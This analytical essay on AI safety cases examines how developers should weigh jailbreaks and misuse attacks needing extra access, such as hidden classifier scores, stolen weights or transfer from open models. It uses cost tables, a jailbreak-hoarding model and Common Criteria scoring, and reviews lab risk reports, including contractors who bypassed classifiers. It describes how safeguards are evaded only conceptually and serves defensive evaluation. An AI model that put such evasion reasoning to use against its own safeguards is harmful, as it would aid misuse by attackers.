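The developer also has to decide how much of the harm done by a distilled copy to attribute to its own model. It should count only the difference the model's replies made, including how much sooner the copy's dangerous ability arrived, since the distiller might have been able to train a nearly equal model without them. The developer can estimate this difference by training the same base model with and without the replies, then retraining both as an attacker would.

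### The arguments for a released model

A developer that wants to publish weights has to defend the release without most of its usual safeguards. The simplest defence is that the model could not help much with serious harm even after hostile retraining, which was OpenAI's main finding about gpt-oss. The main objection is that later attackers will have better tools and data, which a developer can answer by testing with the best tools available and requiring a wide margin. This is persuasive for a weak model, or for a subject where essential knowledge is hard to obtain, but no longer for hacking, now that K3.1 Pro can exploit four in five recent flaws in Moonshot's test.

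Developers can argue instead that a release adds little to what people can already download. Wallace and colleagues found that other open models scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most biology tests, and concluded that the added risk was small. They had retrained only gpt-oss, so the comparison probably overstated the added risk, which makes their conclusion more cautious.

Many small steps can add up, though. If each release raises the danger by 5 per cent, each one looks minor, but 15 of them double it. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about their own argument. In hacking, the baseline has risen quickly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open model for cyberattacks in June 2026. K3 scored only 33.3 per cent on Moonshot's test, but DeepSeek's model had reached 85.7 per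 cent by October, so Moonshot could release a model that scored 81 per cent without setting a record. A developer can address this by also setting an absolute limit, or by measuring every release against a baseline fixed at one date.

Moonshot aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), and it says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But closed models come with classifiers and bans, so an attacker who can't get Fable to write an exploit gains a lot from a slightly weaker model that will. The fair comparison is with what attackers can actually get closed models to do, which depends on how hard the safeguards are to evade.

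Estimates of how long closed models stay ahead of open ones depend on the measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open model's score on a general index and looks for the first public closed model to match it.

| Comparison | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, on 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, on the same day (Raschka) | 177 days |
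| Best open models in general ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 in cybersecurity (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*) | 6–7 months |

The lag grows each day until the next open release. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag may be longer if those models are counted.

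These figures also matter to developers that keep their weights private. If an open model will match theirs within three to seven months, their safeguards may prevent much of the harm only during that time. Likewise, a theft of their weights may add much harm only until the open model catches up. The lag doesn't justify weak safeguards in the meantime, and it could lengthen if open-weight developers hold back dangerous abilities.

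The remaining argument is that society can use the lag to prepare. Moonshot says open models also help defenders, for instance by letting organisations check software that nobody has examined for years. But attackers may move faster. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them.

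Defenders could close that gap by delivering fixes sooner, or by keeping them private until an update is ready. Six months' notice may be enough for a browser maker, but it is probably too little for a hospital with old equipment, and far too little for developing and stockpiling vaccines. A safety case that relies on society's defences therefore needs evidence about the slowest defenders it depends on, such as how many vulnerable systems will have been updated by the day the weights come out.

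## How should a safety case count an attack that needs more access than its attackers have?

Suppose again that a red team finds a universal jailbreak in forty hours by watching a classifier score that customers never see. The developer could leave the result out of its safety case, count it as if customers could see the score, treat it as a bound on what customers might achieve, or weight it by the chance that an attacker gets the same access or a copy of the prompt. The right choice depends on whether someone needs the extra access to use the attack or only to find it. This jailbreak needs the score only for the search, so weighting suits it best, as long as the developer accounts for attackers choosing the easiest route they have.

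### Leaving the attack out

An attack can't harm a service if nobody can carry it out on that service. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a study of what open models can do once their safeguards are removed, makes this point about changes to a model's weights or internal activity, which only someone who holds the weights can make. A safety case for a hosted service therefore shouldn't count a break that relies on retraining the model, because the service doesn't give its users the weights.

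A developer can also honestly leave an attack out of a safety case if they state the exclusion. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) describes a defence that rewrites prompts before they reach the model. It distinguishes attackers who don't know the defence exists, those who know that some such defence is running, and those who know the exact rule it applies. The paper claims no robustness against attackers who know the rule, and its experiments cover only those who don't know the defence exists. Careful readers can see what the results support, but someone reading quickly might miss that the tests used the weakest attacker.

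Excluding an attack because it needs more access to the target than attackers have is a mistake when they can develop it on another model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious users may be able to find flaws in closed models by studying similar open ones, where the provider can't monitor them. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes that a realistic attacker has a weak model without safeguards and a strong one with them, so the attacker has weights, though not the target's. A developer that excluded every attack built on an open model would have missed the prompts that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues developed on gpt-oss, 70 per cent of which worked on GPT-5.

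A narrower exclusion is easier to defend. The developer can leave out an attack if people need the extra access to use it, not just to find it. The developer then has to argue separately that nobody will get that access, which is part of claim C3 in Clymer and colleagues' example. Under this rule, the developer can leave out retraining for a hosted model without a fine-tuning service, but not the forty-hour jailbreak, because people can use it without the extra access once it has been found.

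### Counting the attack in full

The convention that Nasr and colleagues borrowed from cryptography is the best known of six principles that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers. He wrote that a system must not require secrecy and that it should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Claude Shannon later shortened this to the assumption that the enemy knows the system. A developer that strictly followed Kerckhoffs's principle would assume that attackers can see the classifier's score, and would enter the forty hours in its evasion-cost curve unchanged.

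Secrecy may even help attackers. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) uses game theory to study hackers who choose which system to examine. Good hackers report the flaws they find so that the owner can fix them, and bad hackers exploit them. Closed systems cost more to examine than open ones, which deters good hackers more than bad ones because bad hackers usually gain more from a flaw. For example, if examining a system costs $5,000, a good hacker who expects a $3,000 reward will stay away, but a bad hacker who expects to gain $50,000 will still examine it.

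A hacker's chance of finding the flaw first depends on their share of the total skill of everyone looking. Park and Park proved that, with enough hackers, bad ones are more likely to find a flaw first in a closed system than in an open one. This does not require many hackers. If each hacker decides independently whether to examine a system, and five do on average, the chance that nobody examines it is below 0.7 per cent.

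The proof has conditions that matter for AI safeguards. At least some good hackers must be able to examine the open system for free, and the result doesn't automatically hold if everyone faces even a small cost. The proof also concerns who finds a flaw first, whereas a safety case about novices depends on how long they take to find one. The model assumes that examining a system has the same cost for good and bad hackers. A developer can lower that cost for just the people who will report what they find, by showing its scores to a paid red team and hiding them from everyone else. It loses this benefit if it shows the scores to nobody.

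Kerckhoffs accepted that a cipher's users would keep its key secret, and they can easily change the key if the enemy learns it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack. They object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, but they don't think security requires disclosing every detail.

This suggests that a safety case should give a secret more credit if the developer can replace it quickly. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example retrains its classifiers every 24 hours, so what an attacker learned from yesterday's scores is already going out of date. The main model's weights are a much worse secret to depend on, because the developer can't make a stolen copy useless.

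Counting every attack in full would also remove the difference between a hosted model and a downloadable one. Few safeguards survive on a copied model, so no hosted service would pass. Defenders of the rule can answer that it applies to the design and not to the weights, which serve as the key. That limit is sensible, but classifier scores fall between the two. They are not part of the design, and they change whenever the classifier does, but a customer may be able to approximate them with a surrogate model.

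### Treating the attack as a bound or a warning

Engineers test buildings under heavier loads than they expect in use. Che, Casper and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). If a model stays safe after someone tampers with its weights or internal activity, a customer who can only write prompts probably won't be able to make it behave unsafely either.

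The researchers tested this on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, that had been through unlearning meant to remove knowledge of dangerous biology. Most of the versions came from eight unlearning methods at eight stages of training. The researchers attacked each version with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, then measured how many multiple-choice biology questions it got right. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent.

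On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a private prompt attack that most of the team could not access, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. The fine-tuning needed little compute or data, with at most 16 training steps and 128 examples.

The bound holds fairly often, but it can be too loose to be useful. The next table compares the original model with the most successful version from four of the eight methods.

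| Unlearning method | Score before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Prompts recovered only two percentage points from the model that used representation rerouting, while tampering recovered 40. A developer that relied on the tampering result would have to treat that model as almost unprotected. Only TAR had a reassuring bound, but the TAR models' output was often not fluent, so developers would be unlikely to sell them.

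Tampering doesn't set a strict limit on how well prompts can do either. The private prompt attack did better than fine-tuning on five versions, about 8 per cent, and prompts also beat tampering on the original model. All the versions came from one small model. Che and colleagues repeated the work with jailbreaks on only nine models. Fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts, but there were too few models to show whether success at one predicted success at the other.

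Retraining a hosted product's main model shows what that model would do without its refusals, but it doesn't test a separate classifier. If the classifier provides most of the protection, the developer also needs a bound on attacks against it, perhaps from testers who have its weights.

A developer learns more when a model passes a tampering test than when it fails one. A model that stays harmless after serious retraining will probably stay harmless under new prompts, but if it fails, it still has the knowledge, and someone may or may not find a prompt that reaches it. Milder tampering, such as deleting less important weights or training on Wikipedia articles, better predicted how well prompts would work. Adding tampering results to prompt results modestly raised the correlation between predicted and actual worst-case prompt success, from 0.77 to 0.83.

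Next to each warning, the developer can record what event would make the attack a real threat and how the developer will respond if it happens. For the forty-hour jailbreak, that event is someone outside the red team getting the prompt. Without such a plan, critics can fairly object that a warning nobody acts on is the same as leaving the attack out of the safety case.

### Weighting by the chance of access

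The developer could instead weight the attack by how likely each class of actor is to get what the attack needs. A weight of zero leaves the attack out, and a weight of one counts it in full. A lone novice has almost no chance of seeing the classifier's score but might find a finished jailbreak on a forum, while a state might do both. The developer should therefore estimate the chance of getting the access separately from the chance of getting the finished attack.

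Nobody knows these probabilities, and some, such as the chance of theft, are too uncertain for a developer to measure closely. A company that wants to release its product also has a reason to choose low numbers. But a developer that leaves an attack out is in effect setting its probability to zero without having to defend that choice. If the developer writes down an estimate, an outside reviewer can challenge it, and the developer can test whether the conclusion changes across a plausible range.

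Weights don't have to start from nothing, since security evaluators have been turning similar judgements into scores for many years.

### The Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smartcards and operating systems. The standard's evaluation manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), lists five factors for scoring how much an attack demands of the attacker. An evaluator adds up the five scores to get the attack potential that an attacker needs.

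The next table applies the factors to the forty-hour jailbreak. The ranges come from the manual, but the scores in the last two columns are illustrative and are based on the assumption that the developer shares the classifier's score only under a confidentiality agreement.

| Factor | Range of points | Finding the jailbreak with the score in view | Using a copy posted online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (a day or less) to 19 (over six months) | 1 | 0 |
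| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (several kinds of expert) | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (critical secrets) | 3 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (difficult) | 4 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several bespoke kinds) | 4 | 0 |
| Total | | 18 | 1 |

The manual groups totals into five bands: Basic (0–9), Enhanced-Basic (10–13), Moderate (14–19), High (20–24) and Beyond High (25 or more). Finding the jailbreak needs a Moderate attacker, while using a posted copy needs only a Basic one. A product claimed to resist Enhanced-Basic attackers would therefore pass before the prompt leaked and fail afterwards, without any change to the product.

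Several parts of the scheme carry over well to AI. A product fails if a single attack within the claimed level succeeds, however many others it resists. The window of opportunity also covers attacks that need a lot of offline work but only brief access to the product, which describes transfer attacks well. Evaluators must also consider whether freely available tools would let an unskilled person do what once required an expert.

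Under the Common Criteria, evaluators can also report a difficult attack without counting it. They don't have to test attacks that are beyond the assumed attacker's ability, according to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022). They do report known weaknesses that only a stronger attacker could exploit. Guidance from FMV, the Swedish defence agency that runs the body, limits these reports to weaknesses that an attacker one band above the assumed level could exploit. If a product has to resist Basic attackers, the evaluator reports weaknesses that an Enhanced-Basic attacker could use. An AI developer could keep a similar list of attacks that its customers could carry out with one more piece of access, such as logprobs or a leaked design document.

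The points themselves carry over less well. The manual says that they are not mathematically proven and may need adjusting for different technologies. It also warns that several weaknesses together can make a product easier to attack than any one of them would alone.

Smartcard evaluators have already adjusted the scheme to deal with published attacks. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) scores finding an attack separately from repeating it, because someone may post a script on the internet. It then adds the two scores, which makes sense for an attacker who has to do both. But a novice who copies a finished prompt to attack an AI service only has to repeat the attack, so the developer should keep the scores separate.

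GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that writes standards for secure devices, examined how well these schemes suit connected devices. It points out that remote attacks on these devices matter much more than physical ones, that an attack which scales to many devices is catastrophic, and that owners can patch the devices regularly, which they can't do with most smartcards. It also finds that the schemes largely neglect attacks with several parts. A hosted AI model resembles a connected device in all these respects.

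### CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual way to rate flaws in software, on a scale from 0 to 10. It belongs to FIRST, an American non-profit that supports security response teams. Four of its measures describe the access and conditions an attack needs, as Rapid7 (2023), a security company, summarises:

- attack vector, meaning whether the attacker can work over the internet, from a nearby network, from the machine itself or only by touching it;
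- attack complexity, which is low or high depending on the protections in the way;
- attack requirements, which record whether the attack depends on particular conditions;
- privileges required, which can be none, low or high.

A flaw that people can exploit over the internet gets a higher score than one that needs physical contact. CERT/CC's *Attack Vector* explains that more people are in a position to exploit the internet flaw. This scoring is close to weighting an attack by the chance that an attacker has the access it needs, but it uses a few broad categories instead of probabilities.

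CVSS rates the access someone needs to exploit a flaw, regardless of how its discoverer found it. If a researcher needs a program's source code to find a bug that anyone can then exploit remotely, the bug still counts as remote. The forty-hour jailbreak should likewise be rated by the access needed to use it. Almost every attack on a hosted model happens over the internet, though, so the attack vector metric would rarely distinguish between attacks. Most of the useful distinctions, such as whether the attacker needs logprobs or a vetted account, would come under the metrics for attack requirements and privileges.

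In FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, base measures describe the flaw itself, threat measures describe what attackers are currently doing with it, and environmental measures describe the organisation at risk. Threat measures can change from week to week. Rapid7 stresses that the base score shows severity and isn't enough to assess risk. If nobody has supplied threat information, FIRST assumes the worst, so an organisation needs evidence to lower the score.

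A developer can use a CVSS score of 8 or an attack potential of 18 to rank an attack against others, but not to determine whether its safety case holds. To check a threshold in expected deaths per year, the developer needs to estimate how many people will attempt the attack and how many will succeed.

### Attackers choose the cheapest route

Suppose that an attacker has five ways to get enough harmful help from a model. The costs are invented:

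- stealing the weights: $100 million;
- transferring an attack from an open model: $100,000;
- searching with queries alone: $67,000;
- searching with the help of logprobs: $20,000;
- buying and adapting a published jailbreak: $10,000.

An attacker who knows the options will pay $10,000. The average cost of the options is about $20 million, which makes the safeguards look much stronger than they are. The median, $67,000, also overstates what this attacker would pay.

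The developer now considers removing logprobs from its API, patching the published jailbreak, or both.

| Change | Cheapest remaining route | Cost to the attacker | Average of remaining routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Published jailbreak | $10,000 | $20.0 million |
| Remove logprobs | Published jailbreak | $10,000 | $25.0 million |
| Patch the jailbreak | Search with logprobs | $20,000 | $25.0 million |
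| Do both | Search with queries alone | $67,000 | $33.4 million |

Removing logprobs raises the average cost by $5 million but doesn't raise the attacker's cost until the developer has also patched the jailbreak. After that patch, removing logprobs raises the attacker's cost from $20,000 to $67,000, which exceeds the $30,000 budget of the novice in Clymer and colleagues' example. Neither change can do this alone. A developer that tested removing logprobs before patching the jailbreak would see no benefit and might wrongly conclude that it was pointless.

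The cheapest alternative attack also limits how much further work can raise attackers' costs. After both changes, making query-only searches ten times more expensive would add only $33,000, because attackers would switch to the $100,000 transfer attack.

Real attackers don't know what every route costs, and some will waste money on a bad one. That helps the developer, but relying on it is risky because people share information about what works. A combined attack may also be cheaper than any single one. For example, an attacker could prepare prompts on an open model and then refine the best of them with a few hundred queries to the target.

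Averaging is reasonable when it is done over attackers instead of routes. Suppose that the developer has removed logprobs, and that a new jailbreak costing $10,000 reaches 30 per cent of attackers. The other 70 per cent need $67,000 for a query-only search. The average cost per attacker is $49,900, which is above the novice's budget and suggests that novices can't afford an attack. In fact 30 per cent of them can. The developer should work out the cheapest route for each group of attackers, find how many in the group would succeed at that price, and only then add the groups together:

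expected successes = Σₖ *n*ₖ · *s*ₖ(*c*ₖ),

where *n*ₖ is the number of attempts a year by group *k*, *c*ₖ is the cost of the cheapest route open to that group, and *s*ₖ is the share of its attempts that succeed at that cost. Two novices belong in different groups if one has the jailbreak and the other doesn't. The weights enter through the size of each group.

### From evasion time to expected harm

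Clymer and colleagues provide a way to calculate the share of attempts that succeed, although they measure an attacker's effort in time and not money. Their uplift model compares the expected harm with the protected assistant to the expected harm with no assistant at all:

uplift = *R*ₚₒₛₜ − *R*ₙₒₙₑ.

Each risk is the number of attempts per year, *a*, times the damage from a successful attempt, *D*, times the chance that an attempt succeeds:

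*R*ₙₒₙₑ = *a* · *D* · ∫ *p*ₙₒₙₑ(*t*) · *f*(*t*) d*t*

*R*ₚₒₛₜ = *a* · *D* · ∫ *p*ₚₒₛₜ(*t*) · *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Here *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds. The integral averages that chance over patient and impatient attackers.

The first of these two equations differs from the one in the paper, which uses *p*ₚᵣₑ, the success curve for an assistant without safeguards. That seems to be a misprint, since Clymer and colleagues define *p*ₙₒₙₑ for this purpose but never use it. The printed version would subtract the risk posed by an unprotected assistant. Safeguards only slow attackers down in this model, so the uplift could never be above zero and every product would pass.

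The last equation brings in the red team's results. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day to an unprotected model, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Safeguards add an evasion time of *E*(*r*), so

*p*ₚₒₛₜ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ₚᵣₑ(*r*/*Q*).

The attacker gets the same help as before, but later. If 100 requests at ten a day take ten days, and getting them past the safeguards takes another 40, then 50 days with the protected model are worth ten with the unprotected one. Suppose that 60 per cent of attackers would persist for ten days and 20 per cent for 50. The safeguards then cut the number who get through all 100 requests by two-thirds. (The example ignores the paper's rule that an attempt must last more than two weeks.)

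This result depends heavily on the choice of rule. Suppose someone with a copy of the red team's jailbreak needs almost no time to evade the safeguards.

| How the developer counts the jailbreak | Share of attackers who finish their requests |
|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 20% |
| Gives it a 10% weight | 24% |
| Counts it in full | 60% |

A 10 per cent weight means that one attacker in ten has the jailbreak and a 60 per cent chance of finishing, while the others have a 20 per cent chance. If the threshold allows 30 per cent of attackers to finish, the safety case passes as long as fewer than a quarter of them have the jailbreak. The developer therefore needs good evidence only that the share is below 25 per cent, which is much easier to examine than a claim about the exact figure.

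The model assumes that the assistant changes only how much time an attacker needs. Somebody who spends $20,000 on a jailbreak may lose no time but have too little money left for the rest of the project. The developer could convert money into working days, or run the calculation separately for attackers with different budgets. The model also assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, although a real attacker might drop the hardest requests to get through. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They accept that some of its assumptions are false but argue that a developer can make them all err on the side of caution.

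### Why the weights must expire

The weight given to an attack can be right at launch but soon become too low. If the red team's jailbreak has a constant 2 per cent chance of becoming public each month, the chance that it becomes public within a year is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 per cent. This cumulative chance passes the 25 per cent limit in the fifteenth month.

Other changes are harder to predict. The developer may add an API option that gives customers access only the red team had. A better open model may make transfer attacks succeed where they previously failed. Researchers may also find a way to attack without the extra access, as the UK AI Security Institute did in February 2026 when it broke two leading classifiers without seeing their scores. A developer that had given score-based attacks a weight near zero in January would have had to revise that weight within weeks.

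Attackers may also be holding jailbreaks back. The blogger dlscience, in *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, models someone who has found a jailbreak and can use it now or save it for a stronger model. The chance that it still works halves every *h* months. Its value rises by the same amount each time models double in capability, which takes *τ* months. The expected value of waiting Δ months is

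*U*(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/*h*) · (1 + Δ/*τ*),

and the best time to wait is

Δ* = *h*/ln 2 − *τ*,

or zero if that is negative. dlscience takes a doubling time of 4.3 months from the evaluation group METR, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete. If a jailbreak has a half-life of 12 months, the attacker should wait about 13 months, and waiting nearly doubles its expected value. If the half-life is three months, the attacker should use it almost at once.

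This model of attackers who wait is speculative, and it gives no evidence that anyone is waiting. The benefit of waiting could be larger or smaller than the model assumes, and an attacker with an urgent plan may not care about next year's AI system. But if attackers might wait, the fact that nobody has used a serious jailbreak against today's system is weaker evidence that none exists, because attackers may be saving jailbreaks they think will be worth more later. This also gives developers another reason to patch quickly, since attackers have no incentive to save a jailbreak that will soon stop working.

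Certification bodies already put a time limit on some of their evidence. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security asks evaluators to repeat their search of public vulnerability databases if the last one was at least 30 days before the final report. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the evaluations have to bound the risk a month ahead, so each weight should be the highest the developer expects during that month. Some events call for an earlier review.

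| Event | What the developer should review |
|---|---|
| Someone leaks or steals weights, classifier scores or a design document | Every attack it discounted because customers lacked that access |
| The developer adds an API option or restores an old one | Attacks that use the option, alone or with others |
| A stronger open model appears, or one closely related to the product | Transfer attacks that failed before |
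| Researchers publish a method that needs less access | Attacks it discounted for needing scores or weights |
| A jailbreak appears online, or its price falls within the attackers' budget | The share of attackers with a finished copy |
| The developer launches a more capable model | Old jailbreaks, and the chance that attackers have saved new ones |
| Accounts become cheaper or identity checks change | The cost of searching with queries alone |
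| Thirty days pass without any of these | All the weights |

The monthly review is for changes that nobody noticed, such as a careful theft or a jailbreak that circulates only in private. If the developer misses a review, the safest course is to assume the worst, as CVSS does when information is missing, and count the attack in full until someone justifies a new weight.

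## What do developers and evaluators do in practice?

Developers usually say which attackers their safeguards should stop, and some describe what their testers could see. Few give a general rule for how to count an attack that needs more access than those attackers have. Anthropic describes in words how likely such attacks are, OpenAI matches its tests to the access it expects attackers to have, and several documents address theft of model weights separately from misuse.

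### Anthropic's risk reports

In May 2025 Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, the stronger protections it gives to models that may be able to help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It checked that forecast in its February 2026 risk report. It knew of no such jailbreak in more than six months, but it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks that paid testers and outside red teams found privately.

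The forecast is reassuring only if attackers need help for a long time. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works briefly should be of little use. But if a working jailbreak were available one day in ten, an attacker would have one on about nine days of a three-month project. The attacker could save up questions and ask dozens in one sitting. Anthropic says it isn't sure whether a single session could give a non-expert a useful plan, and that it would be less confident in its safeguards if one could.

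The February report considers two groups of attackers. For expert-backed teams trying to develop new weapons, Anthropic argues that its best model at the time could not help them enough (an inability argument). It adds that removing some training data had slightly weakened the model, but that a sophisticated attacker with the weights might undo this by fine-tuning.

Anthropic relies on its safeguards to guard against people with a basic technical background who want to make known weapons. It lists eight ways such a person might get lasting help, one of which it redacted.

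| Route | Anthropic's judgement in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Using a public universal jailbreak | The most likely route, but such jailbreaks are rare |
| Finding a private jailbreak | Plausible, though testers find few |
| Buying a private jailbreak | Unlikely |
| Using the account of a customer exempt from the classifiers | Unlikely, but not implausible |
| Stealing the weights | Very challenging for most attackers |
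| Using a copy that someone else stole and shared | Unlikely |
| Piecing together answers to harmless-looking questions | Unlikely |

This list covers most of the routes a safety case should consider, and it separates stealing weights from using a copy that someone else stole. Anthropic also gives reasons, for example that someone selling a jailbreak would have to hide it from Anthropic, which pays up to $45,000 for a new universal one, and that the buyer would risk detection.

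However, risks described with words like "unlikely" are hard to add up. Readers could reasonably take "unlikely" to mean a 1 per cent chance or a 5 per cent chance. If each of the six routes below the first independently gives a determined attacker a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 6 per cent. If each gives a 5 per cent chance, it is about 26 per cent.

Far more people had access without the biological classifiers than the February report suggested. Anthropic listed up to 10,000 exemptions for one life sciences company, a few hundred for other users, and a government product for people with security clearances. Constantin reports that roughly 50,000 contractors also had chats that ran without the classifiers. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers the classifiers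 are supposed to stop.

The August report also disclosed that a few contractors had found a way to get a key to Mythos Preview and use it without restrictions. Anthropic reviewed their logs and judged the risk low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi sensibly concludes from these incidents that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have avoided them instead. Red-team hours would not have predicted either failure, because neither involved a jailbreak.

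### A severity scale with no axis for access

thezvi finds it odd that the August report leaves cyberattacks out of its main threats. Anthropic deals with them in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, and in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. Anthropic published the scale in 2026, when it made Fable 5 available again. It hopes that developers and governments can use such a scale to discuss a jailbreak in the same terms.

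The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, for information only, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, critical. Each level should be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

- capability gain: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- breadth: how many targets and kinds of attack it works on;
- ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack;
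- discoverability: how easily an attacker could get the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the graders add the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise this level if they think it understates the danger, for example because the flaw will take a long time to fix or is more dangerous when combined with another one. They can't lower it, which prevents a developer from explaining away an embarrassing score.

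The floor applies to only one assessment. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have rated as severe then. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output adds nothing and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0.

None of the four axes measures the access an attack needs. The illustrative ratings below compare two attacks that differ in this respect. The first is the forty-hour jailbreak, assumed here to unlock a wide range of expert hacking help. The tester needed the classifier's score to find the prompt, but anyone can use the prompt without it, and the tester has told only Anthropic. The second is a published method that needs the classifier's score again for every request.

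| Axis | Forty-hour jailbreak, kept confidential | The same jailbreak, posted online | Published method that always needs the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Highest | Highest | Highest |
| Breadth | Highest | Highest | Highest |
| Ease of weaponization | Highest | Highest | Lowest |
| Discoverability | Zero | Highest | Highest |

The scale handles the forty-hour jailbreak fairly well. The jailbreak's discoverability rating is zero while the prompt is confidential and rises if the prompt leaks, which roughly weights the attack by the chance that someone obtains it.

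No customer can use the published method, because no customer sees the score it needs. But if all four axes have the same maximum, the method gets the same total as the confidential jailbreak, and the floor prevents graders from marking it down. Adding the axis scores lets a high mark on one axis make up for an impossibility on another. Anthropic already avoids this for capability gain, where a zero ends the scoring. It could do the same for attacks that nobody outside the company can carry out, and record what would have to leak for outsiders to carry them out.

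Discoverability also combines difficulty with secrecy. A technique can score zero because it takes months of specialist work to find or because a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. Confidentiality doesn't stop a criminal from finding the same technique independently. If the reporter found it in an afternoon, a zero would be badly misleading, although graders could instead give it a full score because it is so easy to find that it might as well be public.

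These problems affect how to read Anthropic's system cards. In the September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. If "critical" has the same meaning as in the draft scale, a powerful jailbreak known only to a trusted tester might not count, because its discoverability would be zero. The statement would then be better evidence of which jailbreaks attackers can currently get than of how strong the classifiers are.

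The June card shows how much a jailbreak could add. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cyber request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers it, and Anthropic found that Fable therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. A jailbreak would add the difference between Opus 4.8 and the unprotected model, which scored far higher on skills such as writing exploits. Anthropic made the same kind of argument for its November release in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), saying that it can offer Fable to everyone because of the model's safeguards.

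### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework comes closest to stating a rule about access. It calls for tests that approximate what the attackers in its threat model could get from a model, using methods adapted to the access those attackers will have. These methods include fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained a copy to be as dangerous as it could make it.

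A team testing a hosted model with only a customer's access would never have found the forty-hour jailbreak. OpenAI has given outside testers more access than customers have. It gave UK AISI models without guardrails, for example.

Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches a capability level the framework defines as critical, the company develops and tests safeguards and writes a safety case, which a governance body reviews before general release. The framework handles weight theft separately, by recommending a security level for each capability level. The February 2025 version recommended security in line with RAND's SL2 for its first level of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability. SL2 is not meant to stop crime syndicates or insiders.

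Separating the two questions lets specialists handle each, but the company still has to add the risk from theft to the risk from the service, because novices could use a copy stolen by a syndicate.

The Frontier Model Forum's industry report *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) explains that practices differ because developers choose safeguards according to the attackers they expect, the way they offer the model and the risk they will accept. Developers of open-weight models may need different practices. The report describes testing safeguards one at a time, which finds each layer's weaknesses earlier, and testing them together, which gives a better idea of what customers will face. Clymer and colleagues' example safety case tests the parts separately and combines the results because, as the AI Security Institute explains, testing every safeguard at once is often impractical.

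### What different tests can support

Testers' access ranges from sending a single prompt to using a model with its safeguards removed. UK AISI's testers have had classifier scores, details of the safeguards and exemption from bans. According to thezvi, the August risk report suggests that UK AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. That may reflect its testers' skill as well as their access. Either way, a developer without such a partner would see fewer new jailbreaks and think its safeguards were stronger.

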